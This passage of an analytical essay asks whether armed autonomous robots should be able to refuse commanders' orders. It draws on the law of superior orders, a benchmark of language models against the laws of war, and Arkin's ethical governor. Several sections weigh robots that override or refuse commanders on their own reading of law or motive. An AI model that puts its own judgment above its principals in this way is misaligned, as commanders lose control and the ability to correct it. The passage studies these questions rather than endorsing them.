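| Military vehicles in every 100 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Chance that a flagged vehicle is military |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 4.95 | 16% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 68% |
| 90 | 85.5 | 0.5 | 99% |

So a manufacturer can't say how reliable a flag is without knowing where the robot will stand. Heller's 95-per-cent rule depends on how accurately the probability of a match is estimated, and that estimate has to account for the mix of military and civilian vehicles in the area. If 10 of every 100 vehicles are military, the detector can wrongly flag no more than one civilian vehicle in 180 for 95 per cent of its flags to be correct.

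Requiring the robot to flag a target twice before firing might help. If the errors on each look were independent, about 98 per cent of the targets it fired on would be military. But often they won't be independent. A farm truck carrying irrigation pipes, for example, may look like a rocket launcher in every picture the camera takes.

People are harder to classify than vehicles because a civilian's protection can change with his conduct. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that civilians are protected from direct attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. A farmer who fires a mortar at the bridge is a lawful target while he fires. If he gives up fighting and goes back to ploughing, he is protected again, and he looks the same to a camera as a neighbour who never fought.

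### Turning the law into a checklist

Lists of legal duties for military machines are easy to find. The list in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes an "Autonomy Under Law Architecture", includes distinction, proportionality, precautions and a legal review of each new weapon. Someone still has to turn each duty into steps that software can check.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models against the laws of war, written as checklists. Three experts in military law turned the legal principles into these checklists. The one for proportionality compared expected advantage with expected harm, using earlier cases. The researchers took 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and asked nine models to recommend a course of action. Three language models then marked the answers, and the majority decided whether each was lawful.

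The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, complied with the law in 92 per cent of the cases where a legal constraint applied, and the worst, Llama-3.2-3B, in 31 per cent. Disproportionate force accounted for 38 per cent of violations, attacks on protected sites for 27 per cent, and indiscriminate attacks on civilians for 19 per cent. Models whose output mentioned more of the relevant constraints also broke fewer of them, so Li and colleagues concluded that most violations came from failing to recognise that a rule applied. If so, getting the machine to recognise when a rule applies will help more than writing better rules.

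The low scores matter for robots because they came from models small enough to run on a laptop, and a robot with no link to a data centre might have to rely on a model that small. When the researchers compressed Llama-3.2-3B further to save memory, its compliance fell from 31 to 7.5 per cent.

The high scores call for some caution. They measure agreement with the checklists, so if the experts got proportionality wrong, a model could score well by making the same mistake. The three models that did the marking were also among the nine tested. The paper dates its tests to January and February 2026, but OpenAI didn't release one of the models, GPT-5.4 Pro, until March. The study compares the models with one another and not with human officers, so it can't show whether any of them meets Lin and colleagues' standard of fewer unlawful acts than human soldiers.

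Drinkall avoided the need for a proportionality checklist. He had three older models, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, play nations in 90 simulated crises, and counted how often they breached the principle of distinction by choosing purely civilian targets. All three did, from about 0.9 times per simulation for Gemini-2.5 to about 3.5 for LLaMA-3.1. For proportionality, he could only record how many civilian deaths each chosen strike implied and leave a human to judge whether the number was legally excessive. The average rose from 16.5 early in the simulations to 27.7 late in them.

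### Narrower tasks

If the whole of the law is too hard to program, an army could give the robot a task that requires less of it, such as following Canning's rule of targeting weapons, not people. A tank is easier to recognise than a fighter without a uniform, and it is a military objective by its nature, so the robot doesn't have to work out whether someone who looks like a civilian has been fighting.

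The rule also keeps the robot away from objects with both civilian and military uses, such as power stations and the bridge itself. Drinkall notes that the law has no separate category for these. Such an object is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. The robot can't tell from the object's shape whether it meets these conditions.

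But recognising the weapon isn't always enough. A tank's crew may be climbing out with their hands up. In some places farmers carry rifles to protect their animals, so a robot that attacked every rifle would endanger civilians. Targeting only weapons makes distinction easier, but it doesn't make proportionality easier to judge, because a working enemy tank may be parked beside a school.

Another option is to send the robot only where there are almost no civilians. The CAPTOR mine has this advantage because submarines rarely carry civilians. On land, an army might clear a valley of civilians and let the robot attack military vehicles there. This would move the robot from the middle row of the table to the bottom row, where 99 per cent of flagged vehicles are military.

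The detector still flags 5 per cent of the vehicles belonging to civilians who remain, so that figure is less reassuring for them. Clearing the valley reduces the number of wrong attacks only because fewer civilians are there. It could even increase the risk to those who stay. If the programmers tell the robot that nine vehicles in ten are military, it will need less evidence to classify a doubtful one as a target. Yet a family that ignored the order to leave, or came back for its animals, is still civilian and protected by law. Someone therefore has to check that the valley is still empty of civilians and withdraw the robot's permission to fire if it isn't.

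A narrow task also protects people only while the robot keeps to it. If an officer orders the robot out of the valley and into the next village, its detector will still flag one civilian vehicle in twenty, but the village will have many more civilian vehicles.

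## When must a human soldier refuse an order?

A human gunner whose officer sends her into that village could object, but armies give her strong reasons not to. Sergio (2026), in *Fulfilment of duty and unlawful orders*, a study of Italian military law, attributes the efficiency of armed forces partly to binding orders and prompt obedience. Soldiers under fire can't debate each instruction, and a crew holding the left bank of a river relies on another crew to obey its orders to hold the right.

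Obedience can also protect civilians. Under the Lieber Code, the US Army's rules of 1863, an officer could kill a soldier on the spot for ignoring an order to stop committing a violent crime. Grimal and Pollard (2021) note in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* that a British soldier who disobeys a lawful command now faces up to ten years in prison.

A soldier must obey only lawful commands within an officer's authority. *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness*, Walker-Munro's brief on Australian law, gives the example of an officer who tells a soldier to walk his wife's poodle, which he has no authority to order. If an order falls within the officer's role and isn't clearly illegal, the soldier may presume it is lawful. She can't refuse it just because it is risky or badly thought out.

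### From Nuremberg to Rome

Suppose a soldier shoots prisoners because her captain told her to, and a court tries her for it. If she pleads that she was obeying orders, she is using the defence of superior orders.

Under the 1945 charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried the leading Nazis, acting on an order did not free a defendant from responsibility, though the judges could reduce his sentence because of it. The judges added in their ruling that the true test was whether he could have made a moral choice. Read strictly, the charter does not excuse a soldier who had no way of knowing that her order was unlawful.

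An Israeli court took up that problem after a massacre in 1956. On the eve of the Sinai campaign, Israel declared a curfew in Arab villages while people from Kafr Qasim were still in their fields. They hadn't heard about it, and Israeli forces shot dead 49 of them as they came home, according to Al-Monitor (2016). At the trial, Judge Benjamin Halevy ruled that the order to shoot them was "patently unlawful", and that such illegality must wave "like a black flag" over an order. Ynetnews' *The blatantly illegal order of the 'regulation bill'* quotes him as saying that it must be illegality that "pierces the eye and revolts the heart", which excluded formal or obscure defects.

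The trial established the doctrine of the manifestly unlawful order in Israeli military law, according to *Black flag at a crossroads*, a history of the case. An order is manifestly unlawful if its illegality would be obvious to any reasonable soldier. Under the doctrine, a soldier can be punished for obeying an order to shoot farmers walking home, but not for missing a technical flaw in her orders.

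The "black flag" test for manifestly unlawful orders is harder to apply when the soldier never sees the victims. In 2023, Eli Bachar, a former legal adviser to Israel's security service, argued that black flags had flown over the order for an airstrike that May. Just Security reports that his reason was that the commanders did not deny knowing that around ten innocent civilians would die. But under the proportionality rule, that number alone doesn't make a strike unlawful. A pilot would have to weigh it against the military advantage before she could tell whether the order was manifestly unlawful.

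Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, also uses the test of manifest unlawfulness. The plea of superior orders succeeds only if the soldier was legally obliged to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so the plea mainly helps people accused of war crimes.

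This is more lenient than the Nuremberg rule, and lawyers still disagree about it. The Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein held to the "no defence" view until his death, according to the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* (2024). The court has said little about the plea, which its judges first addressed in three pages near the end of an 822-page judgment, according to the Lieber Institute's *Al Hassan Symposium*.

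Even a successful plea doesn't make the killing lawful. Vallini (2026) argues in *Ordine guidance, ordine coercion* that an order can sometimes excuse the person who obeyed it but can never justify the act.

### The American and German standards

In an American court-martial, obedience to orders is a defence unless the accused knew the order was unlawful, or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. Grimal and Pollard call this a narrow standard. The soldier has to recognise clearly unlawful orders and obey the rest.

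German soldiers have more grounds for refusal, for historical reasons. From 1934 they swore unconditional obedience to Hitler personally. Today they need not carry out an order that violates human dignity, serves no official purpose, or requires more than anyone could reasonably expect of them. Training slides from the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, give humiliating someone as an example of violating human dignity and cleaning the boss's private car as an example of serving no official purpose. A soldier may refuse on any of these grounds, but *must* refuse if carrying out the order would be a crime.

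Germany's Federal Administrative Court went further in 2005, when it acquitted a major who had refused two years earlier to keep working on a military software project. He feared the project would support the war in Iraq, which he thought illegal. A military court had demoted him to captain. According to Schultz, in *Was the War on Iraq Illegal?*, the judges who acquitted him asked whether his decision of conscience was serious, deep and absolutely binding on him, not whether it was right.

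The judges also listed seven grounds that could permit or require a German soldier to disobey. One covers orders that are impossible, contradictory or pointless because the facts have changed, such as an order to hold a bridge that has already collapsed. The judges didn't say whether any of them applied to the major. They found "grave concerns" about the war's legality but did not call it illegal, which in Schultz's view left the burden on each soldier's conscience.

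First Lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to deploy to Iraq in 2006 for much the same reason as the major. The American court treated the decision to send troops as a political question and would not hear his argument. He left the army with an "other than honorable" discharge. Both cases concern the legality of a war, which is a separate question from whether soldiers must refuse to fight in an unjust one, so they mostly show how far each country lets soldiers refuse orders on grounds of conscience.

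Germany gives soldiers less room to refuse orders than the 2005 judgment suggests. According to *Ein Ministerium windet sich*, a hostile account by the civil-liberties group Humanistische Union, the defence ministry later argued that professional soldiers accept narrower limits because they volunteered. The same court, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht (2025), has since upheld the removal from service of a soldier who repeatedly refused orders to be vaccinated against COVID-19.

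### One order under three standards

Grimal and Pollard compared the rules of nine countries and reduced them to three "tracks", as a basis for a test that machines could apply to orders. American rules are closest to Track 1 and German rules to Track 3.

| Track | Care the soldier must take before an attack | When she refuses an order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (narrow) | Reasonable precautions, with regard to the wider mission | Only if she knows, or should know, that it is manifestly unlawful |
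| 2 (central) | Every practicable precaution | If it would breach the customs of war or any applicable treaty |
| 3 (wide) | Every necessary precaution, and the means that minimise civilian harm | She also considers human dignity, her own ethics, the chance of success and national policy |

Suppose a sniper in a farmhouse fires at the bridge at noon and then stops. At one o'clock, the captain orders a mortar crew to destroy the house. A small drone could look through the windows within ten minutes, but the captain doesn't want to wait. A ceasefire begins at two, and the government has told its forces to avoid new fighting until then.

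On Track 1, the crew probably fires, because a house that a sniper has just used is a plausible target and an ordinary person would not see the order as criminal. On Track 2, the crew refuses to fire until the drone has checked the house. The First Additional Protocol requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and waiting ten minutes does little harm while nobody is shooting.

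If the drone finds the sniper alone in the house, a crew on Track 2 has no further objection. A crew on Track 3 might still refuse, because killing him would achieve almost nothing an hour before a ceasefire and would go against government policy. But if the crew is wrong and the sniper is guiding an attack due at half past one, the army could lose the bridge because the crew refused. An army that allows wider grounds for refusal depends more on its soldiers' judgement of matters they know little about.

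The tracks are simpler than the rules behind them. Grimal and Pollard built them largely from phrases in military manuals, and some countries don't fit neatly into one track. In their text they describe Canada's standard as wide, but in their table they put it in the central group. They also treat the German grounds as part of a duty to disobey, although most of those grounds only permit a soldier to refuse.

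### Ask, decline, report, intervene

The mortar crew can do more than fire or refuse.

The crew can *ask for clarification*. Walker-Munro says that soldiers must ask when an order is ambiguous, and must act within the laws of war if no answer comes. The crew might ask whether anyone has checked the house for civilians. The captain may have information that settles the question, or may realise that nobody has checked.

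A crew can *decline* an order, which means not carrying it out. Customary international law requires this when the order is manifestly unlawful. But declining only keeps the crew itself from taking part, since the captain can give the same order to another crew.

The robot can report the order to someone other than the captain. The First Additional Protocol requires states to make commanders report breaches to the competent authorities, but commanders can only report breaches they know about.

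Or it can *intervene* to stop others. During the My Lai massacre in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between US troops and Vietnamese villagers and told his crew to fire on the troops if they attacked the villagers. The law places the duty to prevent crimes mainly on commanders. CJAD's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)*, an entry in a legal database, reproduces a 2002 German statute under which a commander who fails to prevent a subordinate's war crime faces the same punishment as the subordinate. A private has no subordinates, so the statute gives them no such duty.

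### Orders that rely on a machine

An order can also be unlawful because a machine has given the officer bad information. Suppose an autonomous system mistakes a farm truck carrying irrigation pipes for a rocket launcher, and the officer orders a gunner to destroy it. The order sounds like any lawful order to destroy a rocket launcher, so the gunner sees no "black flag" marking it as manifestly unlawful.

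Walker-Munro therefore argues that much of the work must be done before an order is given. Soldiers and commanders must be able to take reasonable steps to check the system's output, for example by comparing it with observations from the ground, the air or a satellite. No decision should rest on the system alone. The gunner must be aware that the order might be unlawful and be willing to ask about it. The extent of her legal duty depends on her rank, her experience and whether there is an emergency.

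Walker-Munro doesn't think soldiers need a deep understanding of the system to trust it, and compares them to airline passengers who trust an autopilot because it is highly reliable. But the comparison is weaker in war, where the enemy is trying to fool the system, and he warns that past reliability doesn't guarantee future performance. His checks also take time, and an army may have bought the system because it is fast.

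### What does not transfer to a machine

Much of this law would not fit a robot in the gunner's place, because the law assumes that whoever receives an order has knowledge, a conscience and something to lose.

Asking for clarification requires the least knowledge, since a robot need only detect that information is missing. To decline, report or intervene, it must recognise that something is wrong. According to a teaching text from the International Committee of the Red Cross, a soldier who obeys an illegal order commits a war crime if she knew, or could reasonably have been expected to know, the circumstances that made it illegal. Grimal and Pollard expect robots to carry complete databases of the laws of war, but a robot with such a database could still fail to see a white flag. "Manifestly unlawful" means obviously unlawful to an ordinary person, so an engineer can't use the definition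 to determine how certain the software should be before it refuses.

The law excuses soldiers who obey an unlawful order if its illegality is not obvious, because most soldiers are not lawyers and it would be unfair to punish them for the mistake. This concern does not apply to robots, so an army could require a robot to refuse any order it can identify as unlawful, however technical the reason.

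**Conscience.** The German major's defence depended on whether his moral decision was sincere. In Canada, a manifestly unlawful order is one that "shocks the conscience of every reasonable, right-thinking person", and Halevy's test appeals to the heart. Grimal and Pollard list three main reasons for refusing an order: to deter a wrong, to follow one's conscience and to avoid harm to oneself. They think only the first arguably applies to a machine. Its makers would have to work out in advance which orders would shock people, and describe them in terms the software can detect.

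A soldier can go to prison for disobeying a lawful order or for obeying a criminal one. Vallini distinguishes orders that guide a soldier from orders that coerce her, and allows that duress can sometimes excuse obedience. Bad information can mislead a robot, but it doesn't fear punishment, so neither a captain's threats nor the prospect of a trial can affect whether it shoots prisoners.

A robot might be better at reporting because it has no fear. A soldier who reports her captain risks her career, whereas a robot could automatically send a record of every order to a military lawyer, as long as the captain can't switch this off. Letting a robot intervene is more dangerous. Thompson knew that he might have to answer to a court for threatening American troops, which gave him a strong reason to be sure of the facts first. A robot that mistook a lawful attack for a massacre would have no such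 reason to hesitate before turning its gun on its own side.

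## Should an armed robot be able to refuse an order?

A robot refuses an order when the order fails a test that its makers built in. This takes neither conscience nor courage. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a commander orders a robot to attack a house where she knows insurgents are hiding. The robot's sensors, which work through walls, detect many children inside. The robot refuses because its rules of engagement require it to minimise civilian casualties.

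The commander has done nothing wrong, since the order is lawful as far as she knows. A human gunner would probably have fired, and the law would probably have excused him, because he couldn't see the children either. Lin and colleagues ask, but don't answer, whether the army should defer to the officer or to the robot, which may have more information about the house.

The robot has detected children in the house, and the commander doesn't know they are there. But she may know something else that bears on whether to attack, such as that the insurgents are about to fire rockets at a crowded market, in which case the attack could be lawful even with children inside. The robot's instruction to minimise civilian casualties leaves this out. Taken literally, it forbids every attack that might hurt a civilian, because the robot always causes the fewest casualties by holding fire.

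The example therefore makes a better case for a robot that tells its commander about the children than for one that overrules her.

### Who answers for the consequences?

Suppose the robot holds its fire, and an hour later insurgents from the house ambush a patrol and kill three soldiers. Lin and colleagues ask who would be responsible for the consequences of a refusal, but don't answer the question. The insurgents did the killing, but the soldiers' families will still want to know why nobody destroyed the house first.

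Lin and colleagues think it may be too simple to hold the commanding officer responsible for all unlawful harm her robots cause, because a manufacturer or procurement officer may be at fault for inadequate testing. Holding her responsible is even less appropriate when a robot refuses an order, since she ordered the attack that might have saved the patrol. It would be fairer to assign responsibility according to why the robot held its fire.

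| What happened at the house | Who should answer for the refusal |
|---|---|
| Children were inside, and the attack would have been unlawful | Nobody in the army. A human gunner who knew about the children should have held fire too |
| Children were inside, but the attack would have been lawful | Those who wrote rules of engagement stricter than the law, and so accepted more risk to their own troops |
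| The sensor mistook goats for children | The manufacturer if the sensor was faulty, or the officers who fielded it without proper tests |
| The robot reported the children, and the commander did nothing more | The commander, who could have surrounded the house or warned the patrol |

If tests showed that the sensor wrongly detects children in one house in a thousand, and the army reasonably accepted that rate, then the patrol was unlucky and nobody is to blame.

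Critics of autonomous weapons often worry about deaths for which nobody is responsible. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, by Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, summarises Robert Sparrow's 2007 argument that a state may not wage war unless it can justly hold someone responsible for the enemy deaths it causes. Sparrow argued that a state can't do this when a sophisticated autonomous weapon does the killing. His argument doesn't extend to refusals, because the state did not cause the patrol's deaths and the people who did are easy to identify.

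Grimal and Pollard consider whether a robot that wrongly disobeys should itself face consequences. They observe that losing pay or leave would hardly motivate it, and that the simple answer is to reprogram it.

The danger of reprogramming robots after each disaster is that an army will tend to make them more obedient each time, because it will hear mostly about refusals that went badly. When a robot wrongly refuses an order, soldiers may die and their army will hold an inquiry, but there is no inquiry when a robot rightly refuses to attack a house and the children inside survive.

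### Why let a robot refuse?

Human soldiers often obey orders that they should refuse. Besides the fear of punishment, Grimal and Pollard list political and financial pressure, patriotism, loyalty to the group and the fear of being called a coward. A robot feels none of these. Grimal and Pollard compare machine refusal to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which lowers the nose when the pilot has raised it too far. They acknowledge that such a system can also be dangerous, since a malfunctioning one led to the grounding of every Boeing 737 Max in 2019.

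Amnesty International objects to autonomous weapons partly because they cannot "refuse an illegal order". Arthur Holland Michel quotes this objection in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons* (2026) and points out that it implies the weapons would be less of a problem if they could refuse such orders.

A robot's inability to refuse orders may matter most away from the battlefield. Lin and colleagues list controlling potentially hostile crowds among the jobs that robots might take over from soldiers. Suppose a president who has lost an election orders 200 soldiers to fire on protesters in the capital's main square. He needs most of them to obey but can't be sure they will. Some have friends in the crowd, others fear a trial under the next government, and once a few lower their rifles, it is easier for the rest to do the same. With 200 obedient robots, he would need only the few people who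 operate them to obey. The soldiers' ability to refuse limits his power, and replacing them with robots would remove that limit without any change in the law.

A robot that refused to fire on civilians would restore part of that check. It would stop a colonel who gave the order on his own authority and couldn't alter the software. It would do much less to stop the president, whose defence ministry could install new rules or tell the robots that the protesters were combatants. He would need to change the robots' program only once, instead of winning over large numbers of soldiers.

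A robot that refuses only unlawful orders would still obey an order to shoot an enemy soldier washing in a river, whom many human soldiers would spare. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) base an argument against autonomous weapons on this difference. They retell a story from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier ran along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but didn't, partly because a man in that condition was "visibly a fellow-creature".

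Shany and Shereshevsky argue that the laws of war leave soldiers room to hold their fire, because they permit force against lawful targets but never require it. An autonomous weapon might always use all the force the law allows against every target it can find. They also think that people on a battlefield need to be able to believe that events could still turn out differently, even if only because someone acts on a whim, and they consider this belief part of human dignity.

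They would drop their objection if autonomous weapons greatly reduced the harm done in war. They also accept that a machine programmed to show restraint would weaken their legal argument, though they see few signs that states plan to build one. It is less clear whether such a machine would answer their argument about choice, because its mercy would also be programmed. A programmer who had read Orwell could tell a robot to spare men holding up their trousers, but the next soldier to be spared might be smoking a cigarette or singing. Soldiers in the square might also lower their rifles for reasons nobody had thought to program.

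Still, their argument gives no reason to object to refusal. They want to protect the freedom *not* to shoot, and a commander whose robot sometimes refuses to fire keeps all of that freedom. She loses only the power to make that particular weapon shoot.

### What refusal costs a commander

Armies rely on prompt obedience, so a robot that refuses orders can be a serious problem for its commander. The problem is smaller if she can predict the refusals. If she knows that the robot never fires at a building with children inside, she can plan around this, as she would plan around a tank that can't cross a marsh. It is much harder to plan around a robot that weighs many considerations and reveals its decision only during the attack.

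Grimal and Pollard would allow unpredictable refusals. They want the machine to check whether a human flaw such as revenge or self-preservation lies behind an order, and to reject the order if so, even if the order complies with the laws of war. Suppose a captain's brother died yesterday, and today she orders an attack on the gun position that killed him. The gun is a lawful target, no civilians are near it, and it is still firing at her troops. Her anger would be a good reason to check these facts again, but it wouldn't change them. A robot that refused because it detected revenge would leave the gun in action based on a guess about her feelings.

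Grimal and Pollard are more cautious about nuclear weapons. In their example, a president orders a nuclear strike during a war, the order reaches a submarine commander and a general with other launch sites, and then all communications fail. A machine might block the order if it looks suspicious, which they call preventative refusal, but they doubt that states would install such a system. They propose passive refusal instead, in which the machine would give the commander a word of caution, something like a gut feeling, and leave the decision to him. This keeps strategic decisions in human hands, as they intend, but it also makes the safeguard weakest for the order that would do the most harm if it were a mistake.

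Lin and colleagues raise a further concern that letting robots refuse orders may widen the circumstances in which human soldiers can refuse them, "for better or worse". For example, a soldier might argue that if the army tolerates disobedience from a machine, it should tolerate his. This argument is poor because the army designed the machine's refusals but not his.

The other way is more important. Suppose the robot refuses to attack the house, and the commander then gives the order to a mortar crew who heard the robot's report about the children. The crew may now have a duty to refuse an order that they could innocently have obeyed before hearing the report. The robot has widened their grounds for disobedience only by informing them, and an army that intends to follow the law seems to have little reason to object to that.

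If the robot refuses to fire on a house because it has detected children, and the commander orders the mortar crew to fire anyway, she can no longer say that she thought the house held only insurgents. Refusal can therefore make responsibility clearer, provided the robot gives its reason and keeps a record. If it fails to fire without explanation, nobody can tell whether it has detected children or jammed.

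### Has an officer obeyed the law if a machine stopped her breaking it?

Holland Michel has a different worry, which would remain even if every refusal were correct. He defines refusal as a system's rejecting an instruction, or deviating from it, to stay aligned with a higher goal. A chatbot does this when it declines to explain how to make mustard gas, and a weapon would do it by declining to destroy a target because many civilians were close by.

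1. Preventing a person from breaking the law is not the same as enabling her to comply with it.
2. To comply, she must be able to follow the law deliberately when she could have broken it. This ability is her legal agency.
3. A machine that blocks her unlawful orders takes that ability away, because the result no longer depends on what she intends.
4. The more explicitly the machine's goals concern law and morality, the more of her agency it removes.
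5. Lawful use of autonomous weapons is widely thought to require people who can comply with the law, so refusal makes that requirement harder to meet.

If an officer's weapon refuses to break the law, she may appear to have obeyed it, and civilians may be just as safe as if she had. Holland Michel calls her conduct "some third thing", neither quite compliance nor quite noncompliance. He wants people to notice this third thing before they bring it into war, but he doesn't conclude in his summary of the essay that armies should forbid refusal.

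The argument has little force when applied to an ordinary safety catch. If a soldier aims at a prisoner and pulls the trigger with the catch on, the rifle doesn't fire. The catch has no connection with the law, and he can release it with his thumb, so he keeps nearly all of his agency. Holland Michel can agree, since he thinks the loss of agency grows as the machine's goals become more closely tied to the law. But the soldier has still tried to murder a prisoner, and criminal law generally punishes attempts. Likewise, an officer who knowingly orders a robot to shoot prisoners has already done wrong, whether or not the robot fires.

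Suppose the commander herself sets the limit. Before the mission, she tells the robot not to fire at any building with children inside, even if she later orders it to. She is tired and angry, and she doesn't trust the judgement she will have at three in the morning. When the robot refuses her order that night, it is carrying out her earlier decision, and that decision still connects her intention to the law. The same may be true of a commander who picks a robot with this limit over one without it. Grimal and Pollard expect the duty to take precautions to oblige commanders to use such robots. If they are right, choosing one is itself a way of complying with the law.

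The argument is most persuasive when the robot applies its own reading of the law. Suppose it refuses an attack as disproportionate, and the commander can't tell how it weighed the harm against the advantage. The law gives that judgement to the people who plan and decide on attacks. If the robot makes it for her every time, she may stop making it herself and send any order that occurs to her, assuming the robot will catch the bad ones. She would then no longer be trying to comply with the law, and if the robot made a mistake, nobody would have checked the order.

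Yet a human gunner who refuses an unlawful order also prevents her officer from carrying it out, and nobody holds this against her. Holland Michel could answer that the gunner is a legal agent, so when she refuses, at least one person has deliberately followed the law. When a robot refuses, possibly nobody has, unless we count the people who wrote its rules. This difference is real, but it matters much less than whether the people in the house survive, because the laws of war exist to protect them and only incidentally give officers a chance to obey the law.

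### Does it matter who fires when the robot doesn't refuse?

Skerker and colleagues object to killing by autonomous weapons even when it is lawful, so making the weapons better at refusing orders wouldn't satisfy them. They start from the moral equality of combatants, the doctrine that soldiers on both sides may attack each other whether or not their own side's war is just. They explain it as a kind of contract in which a soldier, by taking on the role, gives up his right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who keep the rules, and they give up theirs in return.

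On this account, the soldier gives up the right only to beings who can have duties. Such beings must be able to treat moral rules as moral, which requires some grasp of what a human life is worth. Skerker and colleagues think people get this grasp from knowing that they will die and from caring about their own projects. A machine has neither, so the soldier has given up nothing to it. An enemy officer also cannot pass her permission on to the machine, just as an accountant who is allowed to read a client's papers is not allowed to send them to another firm. If an autonomous weapon wounds the soldier, even one that complies perfectly with the law, he can reasonably resent the officer who sent it.

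They consider an objection in the form of a dilemma. If the weapon is too simple to follow the moral rules of war, it is only a tool, and the officer does the killing. If it is sophisticated enough to follow them, it must be a moral agent, and soldiers can give up their rights to it after all. They grant the first point but answer the second by arguing that soldiers break the rules for several reasons. A soldier may mistake a camera for a gun, react a moment too late, or misjudge what matters. A machine that avoided the first two mistakes could follow the rules better than a soldier does, even if it could not judge what matters at all.

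The house example supports this reply. The robot holds its fire because its sensors are better than the gunner's, which is no evidence either way about whether it understands why children matter.

Skerker and colleagues' account of human soldiers is easier to dispute. They say that teenagers often behave recklessly because they think they are invincible, and that a sense of one's own mortality is part of growing up. But armies send many 18- and 19-year-olds into battle. Heller complains that critiques of autonomous weapons assume a soldier who perceives accurately and understands rationally, and the mature soldier in this contract resembles that one. Skerker and colleagues can answer that a soldier needs only the capacity to appreciate the value of life, even if he doesn't use it at the time. That answer saves the contract, but the enemy soldier then gets little from it, since the teenager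 who shoots him may never have thought about the value of life.

They want to explain why many people find autonomous weapons grotesque, but they don't claim to have shown that these weapons are always wrong. One of them admits that he would mind being killed by a robot no more than being killed by a terrorist.

The objection also depends on the machine choosing whom to attack. In the house case, the commander chose the target, and the robot could only carry out the attack or refuse. If it had obeyed, she would have been the one targeting the insurgents, much as a soldier is when he fires a rifle. The ability to refuse doesn't turn an armed robot into an autonomous weapon, so an army could accept everything Skerker and colleagues say and still build robots that can refuse.

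### Which refusals are worth having?

The arguments apply to different kinds of refusal, depending on what the robot tests and who can switch the test off.

| Kind of refusal | What it might prevent | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stops and reports a fact, and the commander decides | Attacks that the commander wouldn't have ordered if she had known more | Delay, and no protection against a commander who doesn't care |
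| The commander sets a limit in advance | Orders she would later regret | She may need to lift it when the facts change |
| The army sets a limit that the commander can't lift | A captain's order to shoot prisoners, or a colonel's to fire on a crowd | Rules that don't fit the case, and no protection against whoever controls the software |
| The robot applies its own reading of the law | Unlawful attacks that no fixed limit describes | It is hard to predict, and the commander may stop judging for herself |
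| The robot refuses lawful orders because of the commander's motives | Some cruel or careless attacks | It puts a guess about her state of mind above her authority |

Refusals based on a plain fact have the fewest drawbacks. If the robot outside the house shows its commander the children and waits for her decision, she keeps her authority and responsibility, and she decides better. But waiting doesn't protect people if the commander herself is the danger, so the army needs a limit on orders to shoot prisoners or protesters that she can't lift alone. The objections about command and agency are weak here, because no officer has the authority to give such an order and the law already forbids soldiers to obey it.

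The objections to letting a robot refuse are much stronger when it has to decide whether civilian deaths would be excessive. A mistaken refusal can get soldiers killed, an enemy can cause a refusal by keeping civilians close, and the commander may have no way to tell whether the robot is right.

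## How does Arkin's ethical governor decide whether a robot may fire?

Ronald Arkin set out to build a robot that would judge attacks for itself, including whether they would kill too many civilians. He proposed the project to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years, according to Communications of the ACM. He used the first year to survey opinion, the second to design the system and the third to test a prototype. The system's best-known part is the ethical governor, which sits between the robot's ordinary software and its weapons and blocks any attack that fails its checks. Arkin named it after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine running within safe limits.

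### Why Arkin thought robots could do better

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin argues that robots could behave better in war than human soldiers, though he doesn't expect them to behave perfectly. Much of his evidence about the soldiers comes from a survey the US Army carried out in Iraq in 2006. The survey sampled 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines, according to Harben (2007) in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*. It was the Army's fourth study of troops' mental health in Iraq and the first to examine their ethics.

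| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced an ethical situation in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10 per cent of those surveyed said they had mistreated noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property needlessly. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to say so. More than a third of all respondents would allow torture to save a comrade or get important information, and 17 per cent thought troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents.

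An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* said that troops who had such thoughts had not acted on them. This is hard to reconcile with the one in ten who reported mistreating people. But the survey is weaker evidence for Arkin than it looks, because it counted kicks and broken property, while his governor controls lethal force. Evidence that soldiers behave badly also can't show that a robot would behave better.

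Arkin gives six reasons for thinking a robot might act more ethically than a human soldier. The most persuasive is that a robot doesn't need to protect itself. If a car speeds towards a guarded bridge at night, a frightened soldier may fire before he knows who is in it, because he could die if he waits. A robot could wait, and if the driver was a bomber, the army would lose the robot and perhaps the bridge.

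A robot would also feel no anger. It could have better sensors than a person and combine reports from many sources faster. It need not distort evidence to fit its expectations, as the crew of the USS *Vincennes* may have done before they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working beside soldiers could also report their crimes. About half of the troops in the survey would not commit to doing so.

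Several of these advantages depend on technology that did not exist yet. Self-sacrifice depends on the army, which may not want to lose an expensive machine. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) say in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that an ethical robot must value civilian lives above its own survival, but they admit that nobody can guarantee armies will build it that way.

### The four parts of the design

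Arkin's final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), describes a design with four components, one of which is the governor.

| Part | What it does | What Arkin's team built |
|---|---|---|
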